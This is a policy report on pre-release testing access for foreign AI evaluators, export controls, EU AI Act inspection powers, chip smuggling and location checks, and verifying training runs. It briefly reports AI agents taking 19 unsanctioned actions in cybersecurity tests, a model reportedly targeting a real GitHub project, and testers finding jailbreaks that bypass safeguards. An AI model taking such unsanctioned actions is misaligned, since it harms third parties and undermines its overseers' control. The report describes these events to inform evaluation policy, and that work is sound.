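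A developer can offer many grey-box and white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. Whether it needs an export license then probably depends on what the API returns. A tester in London who receives a score for each experiment learns little about how to build the model, but one who receives millions of internal values might be able to reconstruct part of it.

Testers also need time and information. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones. Needing an export license could delay testing further, because US rules allow up to 90 days to settle an ordinary application.

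The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and basic information for minor updates, grey-box access for big jumps in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. The scale is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows how big the jump is until somebody has tested the model.

Deeper access has already produced useful results. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave testers from UK AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems in 2025. Anthropic said the testers found a universal jailbreak that led it to redesign its safeguards.

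### The dispute over UK AISI's access

UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government doesn't normally say which models it is testing, so outsiders often learn about a refusal only from the press.

UK AISI tested Anthropic's models before the launch of Fable 5. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Verdict reports that Anthropic also named the institute among its testers.

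The June order made no exception for allied governments' testers. After the order ended, UK AISI could still test Mythos 5 while Anthropic limited the model to selected US organizations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 cybersecurity test runs in late July.

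Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access to it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic gave no public reason for the restriction.

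De Zoete also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the same in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. So two leading American developers treated the institute differently within days of each other.

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The report, relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells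 OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

The request probably happened, since officials in both countries described it, but neither government confirmed it on the record. It also fits published US policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the voluntary preview in the executive order of 2 June was meant to come before any other "trusted partner" received a model.

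It is much less certain that the White House caused Anthropic's refusal. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it did, but neither Anthropic nor the US government has confirmed this. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is evidence against a complete ban, but it would be consistent with a rule that US agencies test models first, if they had already finished testing Astra.

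On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model. The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its policy after Narayan lobbied for access. Narayan himself spoke of working with Washington "to retain access" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

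Narayan didn't name the other models, so his statement doesn't show that the institute received Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic published a review of the July tests of Mythos 5. They were therefore still cooperating, but on an older model.

Neither government appears to have published the terms of the October arrangement. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

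The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called in July for a regulator that could compel developers to give access to their models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Narayan has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out legislation. A British law would help with a reluctant developer, but it would do little if the US government refused access, because it couldn't remove a US license requirement.

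### The EU's power to demand access

The EU already has the legal power that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. An investigation can go through four stages:

1. **Request information.** The AI Office can ask for documents and other evidence that a developer is following the law.
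2. **Evaluate the model.** It can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. European Commission's *Article 92* explains that it can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
3. **Demand changes.** The developer may have to correct a violation or reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.
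4. **Impose a fine.** The 3% maximum applies to refusing access as well as to breaking the safety rules. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for keeping evaluators out.

The wording on access, "further appropriate technical means", is broad and could include the weights. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules would have expressly covered weights and hosting infrastructure. A developer could argue that white-box tools on its own servers let evaluators do the same work with less risk of theft.

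The first requests for information went out within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when they became public. One set concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

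The Commission didn't name the recipients of its requests, but the news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that they included Chinese companies and that officials were still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but there is no public sign yet that it has used its power to evaluate a model.

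### When EU law requires what US law forbids

Suppose the AI Office demands white-box access to an American model, and BIS has told the developer in a letter that no foreigner may use it without a license. The developer could:

- apply for a license and ask the AI Office for more time
- offer to have American staff run the AI Office's tests
- withdraw the model from the EU, which might not end an investigation into earlier conduct
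- refuse access and risk the fine
- give access without a license and risk prosecution in the United States

Most developers would obey the US order, because a fine is easier to accept than a prison sentence.

The original AI Act has no clause that excuses a developer because another country's law forbids access. However, the Commission can accept a less intrusive form of access. The Act also requires fines to be proportionate, so a developer that had promptly applied for a license would have a good argument for a small fine or none. The EU also has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, but it was aimed at US sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran rather than at ordinary export controls.

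A US license exception partly solves this problem by permitting many exports to agencies of cooperating national governments. UK AISI is part of such a government but the European Commission isn't, so the Commission's evaluators may find it harder to get access. BIS can also rule out license exceptions when it restricts an item by letter.

So neither side's law clearly resolves the conflict, and the two governments would probably have to negotiate. The conflict hasn't arisen yet because the June order ended on 30 June, a month before the AI Office gained its powers. Without such a letter, a test through an ordinary API is unlikely to need a license. A license is more likely to be needed when evaluators ask for weights or source code.

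The Commission could reduce the risk by appointing experts whom BIS would accept, but this would give Washington some influence over who inspects American companies.

Export law can also complicate audits inside the United States, such as those Illinois will require from 2028. If an audit firm in Chicago sends a French employee to examine controlled source code, the developer may need a license to show it to her. The firm could send an American instead, if it had one with the right skills.

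### Joint government tests

Governments have also tested models together. Under an April 2024 agreement announced by AISI, the British and American institutes planned to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding testing agreements with the US institute (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

The two institutes then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. Their testers could also get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Each institute could check its methods against the other's, which is difficult when only one government has access.

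A wider network of government institutes has run three joint exercises since November 2024, mainly to compare methods:

| Exercise | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Institutes need to agree on the details of a test before they can compare results |
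| Early 2025 | Institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime | Safeguards varied by language, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones |
| Mid-2025 | Singapore led tests of AI agents for fraud and data leaks, and Britain led tests of their hacking ability | Choices about how to set up and score an agent can change the result |

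The second exercise shows why one country's tests aren't enough. A team that works only in English could approve a model whose safeguards are weaker in Telugu or Swahili. But the exercises relied heavily on open-weight models, which avoid most of the permission problems. The exercises are therefore better evidence that institutes can agree on methods than that they can obtain one another's most dangerous models.

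### Ways to keep foreign testing possible

Governments could license evaluators in advance, bring them to the developer's premises, or share one government's results with the others. Each option reduces an evaluator's independence in a different way.

| Remedy | Advantage | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advance licenses for named evaluators | They can start as soon as a model is ready | The US government decides who may test American models, and can withdraw its approval |
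| Tests on the developer's premises | The weights never leave the developer's control | The developer controls the computers, the schedule and perhaps the tools, and may see the tests |
| Shared results | The foreign government needs no access | It can't choose the tests or independently check the answers |

An advance license would suit UK AISI best. BIS could approve the institute and its staff once, for agreed kinds of test, and add new testers by name. The license would need a clause keeping it in force if BIS later restricts a model by letter. Otherwise it could stop covering a model just when that model is dangerous enough to need testing. BIS could still revoke the license, so the institute might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed the US government.

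Testing on the developer's premises protects the weights but doesn't avoid export law, because showing controlled technology to a visiting British tester is still a deemed export. It can also reveal the test questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as questions that no developer has seen. A developer that learns the questions could train its next model to answer them, even by accident.

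Secure computing systems could let an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's files. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them for large models. Until then, evaluators can hold back some questions for later tests and have their own staff present when the remaining questions are used.

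Sharing results costs the least and is the easiest option for Washington to accept. UK AISI already exchanges research findings and works on methods with Australia's institute under a similar arrangement (AISI, May 2026). But British officials can't judge from a summary whether American testers tried hard enough to bypass the safeguards. They also fear that Washington alone will review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and the Trump administration hasn't published its AI security framework.

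If the United States insists on testing first, it could at least run questions that UK AISI supplies and return the full answers, with dangerous details removed. Britain would still depend on American staff to run the tests properly, but it could look for the risks it cares about. A deadline would matter as much as the answers, because if US agencies kept a model for the whole 30-day preview and the developer released it the next day, UK AISI could not test it before release.

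## Checking where chips are and what they compute

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how much computing power went into it or whose chips it was trained on. To enforce a chip license, a government has to find out whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. It also has to find out what the chips are computing if it wants to check another country's promise about AI training. Inspectors can already check locations, though not on a large scale. Most methods for checking a training run have worked only in small experiments.

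### Inspections and serial numbers

BIS can send an inspector to a foreign buyer if the host government agrees. The inspector finds the servers and compares their serial numbers with the seller's invoices and shipping records.

An inspector doesn't have to open every server. If 5% of them are missing or fake, the chance that 60 randomly chosen servers include at least one of these is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = about 95%

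Checking a sample of chips works only if the inspector chooses the sample, because the boxes a buyer is willing to open show very little about the others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

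A dishonest buyer can also prepare for an inspection. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people diverting servers to China had set out dummy machines for inspectors to see. An inspector who only reads labels could miss this, so inspectors should also switch on some of the servers and read the serial numbers stored in the chips.

Serial numbers are more useful once somebody has found a missing server. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and on 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Investigators then know which buyer to question first, but not who moved the servers afterwards.

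BIS has few people for this work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, reported in 2025 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone had 55 data centers operating by November 2026, so one officer who spent a week at each would need more than a year to visit them all.

Informants could supply some of what inspections miss, since an employee who helped pack smuggled servers may know more than an inspector can learn in a day. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But the reward depends on BIS collecting a fine, which is difficult if the smuggler is in China.

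### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within:

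- 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km, if the signal went through fiber
- 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km, at the speed of light in a vacuum

The larger figure is safer, because part of the route could be a radio link, which is faster than fiber.

Suppose a license allows a chip in Johor, and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometers from the landmark, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away. A chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply by any route.

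The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply or sending it by a longer route, but making it seem nearer would require a signal faster than light. This makes the method hard to cheat, since a smuggler with a chip in Shanghai wants it to look closer to Singapore than it is.

The guarantee holds only if the right chip sends the reply. The landmark includes a new random number in each message, and the chip signs that number with a secret key stored inside it, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. But if a smuggler extracted the key, a small computer in Singapore could use it to sign replies as if it were the chip.

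A slow reply is much weaker evidence. If an honest operator in Johor has a congested connection and the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the checker can tell only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometers of the landmark, a range that includes Shanghai. The checker would have to try again, use a closer landmark or send an inspector. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

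Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to check where chips are, because GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls, as the Greek news site Liberal explained in 2025.

Measuring signal delay can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and it isn't precise enough to show which side of a border a chip is on. It also can't identify who is using the chip. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Operators have to establish who the user is through checks on their customers. Hoefer also warns that owners could route location signals through other computers to disguise a chip's location. This would fool a system based on internet addresses, but in a system based on signal delay it would only add to the delay.

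### Nvidia's location software

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that data center operators can use to monitor their chips and confirm where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the program, so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the program covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

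Operators run Fleet Intelligence themselves, so it mainly helps honest operators show that they have complied. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the program sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. A smuggler could also choose not to install it. Requiring it could still make smuggling harder if Nvidia stops supplying operators whose chips disappear from the records, because a company that diverted one delivery would then lose future ones.

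Huang conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling," and he called for more cooperation with the government.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. A text dated 29 August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a location mechanism on each covered chip before it is exported or transferred abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

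The bill doesn't necessarily mean putting a tracker inside every chip. A draft from July 2025, also published by the House Rules Committee, would have accepted any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certificates from a US company that securely controls the chips
- signal-delay checks with a trusted landmark

A lenient Commerce Department could choose certificates, which would add little to the promises that buyers already make.

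The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, while the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0. Supporters then tried to add the bill to the annual defense law. By November, the Senate's version of that law contained parts of several chip bills, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. In early December, the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text for the defense law. The Chip Security Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027.

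The chip industry has questioned, at least in public, whether the checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and the company didn't respond to the magazine. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that at least some form of location check is practical.

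Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on the design, since an attacker could do much less with code that can only sign a random number than with a feature that can also switch off the chip.

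### China's suspicion of back doors

Chinese officials don't trust Nvidia to limit chip monitoring to location. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed trackers in some server shipments they thought were likely to be diverted. The trackers were in the packaging or the servers rather than the chips, but that gave Chinese buyers little reason to feel reassured.

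Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors, and argued in August 2025 that adding them would be a gift to hackers. Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial, because nobody can check every circuit in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. China's regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it had a commercial reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia while Huawei was looking for customers.

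### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling, published by CNAS in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate is an informed judgment based on incomplete evidence, such as news reports of individual deals. Kellerman writes in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that 140,000 chips would account for about 10% of China's capacity for training models and 6% of its capacity for running them, with high-end estimates of 40% and 30%.

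Counting documented deals gives a lower figure. The Financial Times examined contracts and company filings and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also reported a price of about $490,000 for a server with eight B200 chips. At that price:

$1 billion ÷ $490,000 × 8 = about 16,000 chips

Over a full year, this would be roughly 65,000, less than half the CNAS median. The two figures are consistent, because reporters find only some of the deals and the Financial Times presented its total as a minimum. But 140,000 is a rough estimate, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

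Criminal cases are better evidence of how chips are smuggled than of how many are smuggled. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes US charges from November 2025 and March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a more recent case.

| Case | What prosecutors allege or proved | Stage reported |
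|---|---|---|
| Charges over routes through Southeast Asia | Defendants sent Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia | Indictment in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, a Texas company | It exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | The company and its owner had pleaded guilty by December 2025 |
| Three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro | They conspired to divert billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China | Charges in March 2026 |
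| A Chinese national | Smuggling of 917 servers | Charges reported in November 2026 |

If the 917 servers held eight chips each, that case alone would involve about 7,300 chips. Prosecutors choose cases they can prove, so adding up prosecuted cases would miss smugglers who hid their activity better.

### Megaspeed

Several governments suspect that Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed went to China, but none had publicly established this by early December 2026. The table lists the main claims and the evidence for them.

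| Claim | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed and six other companies pose a "significant risk" of diversion | BIS | An official judgment of risk, not a finding that diversion happened |
| Servers declared for Malaysia were delivered somewhere else | Singapore authorities | A suspicion under investigation |
| Much of the hardware went through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet | One unnamed Indonesian official | An unconfirmed allegation |
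| Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder | Bloomberg | If correct, that restricted chips reached China, but not that Megaspeed sent them |

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the BIS rule's wording about risk and summarizes a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singapore police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

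Malaysia announced on 13 November 2026 that it was checking whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had re-exported chips. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix needed no Malaysian permit to import the chips but would have needed one to re-export them. Customs records are useful here because an undeclared shipment out of Malaysia would be an offense even if nobody could prove where it went.

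The Indonesian allegation rests partly on a police search. At the FBI's request, officers searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Empty racks are consistent with diversion, but also with chips that never arrived or that the company installed elsewhere.

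Reuters found from shipping records that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a Gigabyte subsidiary, as The Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks* reports. If the 2026 shipments included AI chips, Nvidia's "no sell" decision hadn't stopped server makers from supplying the group.

The report about Shanghai appears in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Alice Huang founded Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang told senators that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China but that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, he acknowledged that Megaspeed might have been smuggling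 in 2025. Megaspeed says reports about its business lack verifiable evidence, and it has announced an audit of its restricted chips. The audit will be persuasive only if someone independent chooses which chips to check.

### How one state could check another's training run

Even a perfect location system can't show what a chip is doing. This would matter if the United States and China agreed, for example, to declare every training run above a certain size. Each would want to check the other's declarations without handing over its own model.

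Suppose one country declares that it trained a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips would have performed:

20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 86,400 × 90 = about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other country could check this in five ways.

**Chip inventories.** Inspectors count all the country's AI chips, including those it says it didn't use. If it has 50,000 chips and says it used 20,000, it also has to account for the other 30,000, which could have performed another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days.

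**Sealed logs.** During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and computes a hash of each saved version, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer gives the inspectors the hashes immediately and keeps the weights. It can't later swap in a different training history, because the hashes wouldn't match.

**Re-running part of the training.** Inspectors choose some segments at random. For each one, they start from the saved weights, repeat the calculations with the same data, and check that the result matches the next hash. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments and falsified 5% of them, re-running 60 would have about a 95% chance of exposing a false one, as in the server inspection. Re-running them would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or two weeks on about 770 H100s. Inspectors can also time each segment. If a segment declared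 to take an hour takes 30 minutes, the chips may have spent the rest of the hour on something else.

Power monitoring can help check how many chips are running. Twenty thousand H100s and their supporting equipment use about 29 megawatts, so a reading of 70 megawatts would suggest a much larger number. Changes in power use can also reveal the type of work, because training repeats the same steps for weeks, while demand for a service with users rises and falls during the day.

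In **hardware attestation**, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself and the software it is running. Inspectors could compare this statement with the declared training program.

Yonadav Shavit combined several of these methods in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his proposal, chips would automatically save occasional hashes of the weights they were processing. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that explain them. A secret run that used 1% of the chips would have about a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Inspectors would need to know where all the chips are, because they can't sample a chip they don't know exists.

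### What researchers have demonstrated

Re-running a segment often gives a slightly different result, because chips round numbers as they calculate and different models of chip may add the same numbers in a different order. These differences accumulate, and even one is enough to change the hash. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that recording certain rounding decisions can solve this. They reproduced training exactly on three kinds of Nvidia chip, using an image model and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2's smallest version has about 120 million parameters, whereas current large models have trillions. Nobody appears to have shown an exact match between Nvidia and Huawei chips, which a US–China agreement might need.

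| Method | What has worked | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Sellers and customs agencies already keep records | Finding chips that nobody recorded |
| Sealed logs | Hashes are in everyday use | AI chips that write tamper-resistant logs automatically |
| Re-running training | Exact matches for small models on several Nvidia chips | Matches for frontier models and between different makers' chips |
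| Power monitoring | Researchers can often identify the type of job on an ordinary cluster | Identifying a job that the operator has disguised |
| Hardware attestation | Nvidia's recent chips can prove their identity and firmware | Proving a whole training run to a rival state |

Attestation is the most convenient method but perhaps the hardest to trust, because the country under inspection holds the chips. In October 2025, university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, when a government could afford much better, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors and used them to also undermine Nvidia's attestation.

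Mathematical proofs could eventually let a developer show that it had trained a model correctly without revealing the data or weights, but they currently take far too long to compute. In a 2024 experiment, the proof for a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. Combining methods makes sense because a government hiding a training run would have to falsify chip records, power readings and training logs consistently, and keep everyone involved quiet.

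### How export rules help and hinder these checks

Export controls give inspectors a good starting point for an inventory. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, a few companies design them, and US rules require sellers to know their buyers. BIS also gets monthly reports on certain shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil. If a country declares 50,000 Nvidia chips and the sales records list 80,000, inspectors know to ask about roughly 30,000 chips.

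But the same rules have encouraged China to make its own chips, and outsiders can't count those reliably. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 100,000 chips. If that many Ascend 910Cs were hidden and ran together at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in China's draft model controls, in about 36 days. They would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's chips are harder to use in large clusters. Even so, the uncertainty about one year's production is large enough to hide a training run of that size.

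Smuggled chips cause a similar problem. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that somebody had broken US law, and it could lose its supplier. Inspectors would get a more accurate inventory if the two governments agreed not to punish companies for chips they declared, but the US would then be forgiving smuggling it has been trying to stop.

Export law could also restrict the inspection equipment. If an American company designed a secure monitoring device around an advanced AI chip, it might need a BIS license to install the device in Shanghai. It might need another license to explain unpublished security technology to the Chinese engineers who have to approve it. Under China's draft catalogue, a Chinese developer might likewise need a license to show foreigners the weights and training methods needed to re-run a training segment.

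Both governments would also have to trust the device. China is unlikely to accept a sealed American device after accusing Nvidia of hiding back doors, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. A method from nuclear arms control research may help. The supplier provides many identical devices, and the other side chooses at random which ones to install and which to take apart. The more devices contain a back door, the more likely the inspection is to find one, so a supplier trying to avoid discovery would have to leave most of them clean. An open design would make the inspection easier and might reduce the licensing problem, because US controls generally don't cover published technology.

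### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China have started talking about AI but are far from inspecting each other's data centers. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

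An incident channel could be useful even without the verification technology. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, officials could explain what had happened before the victim assumed it was a deliberate attack. The announced plans don't appear to include declarations of training runs or chip inventories. Adding them would be a modest next step, though the two sides would first have to agree on how to count FLOP and which runs to report. They could then test the re-running method on a small open-weight model, which would reveal no secrets and show whether American and Chinese chips can produce results that both governments accept.

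## Whether the rules changed who trains frontier models

In October 2026, four years after the first US chip controls, the largest known Chinese training runs used about as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Yet the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls cite the small size of the training runs, while critics point to how short the lag is.

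The two sides predict different things. If the controls work, Chinese developers should have less compute than American ones, do smaller training runs and release comparable models later. If the controls fail, those gaps should close. If they backfire, China's own chip supply should grow faster than it would have if Chinese companies could still buy American chips freely. The backfire claim is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how fast that supply would have grown without the controls.

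### Compute and training runs

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on known computer clusters, gave China 15% in May 2025. The methods differ too much for the two figures to show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese clusters as minimums because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

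Counting chips by country also misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organization that wants tighter controls, included them in a 2026 estimate. According to the Russian news site ServerNews, IFP found that China had access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s, with rented chips accounting for about 1 million of that total. IFP also estimated that the US had a roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute.

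The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and American developers rarely publish their training compute, so the true gap may be wider.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for six models. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests.

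| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Confidence in the FLOP estimate | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
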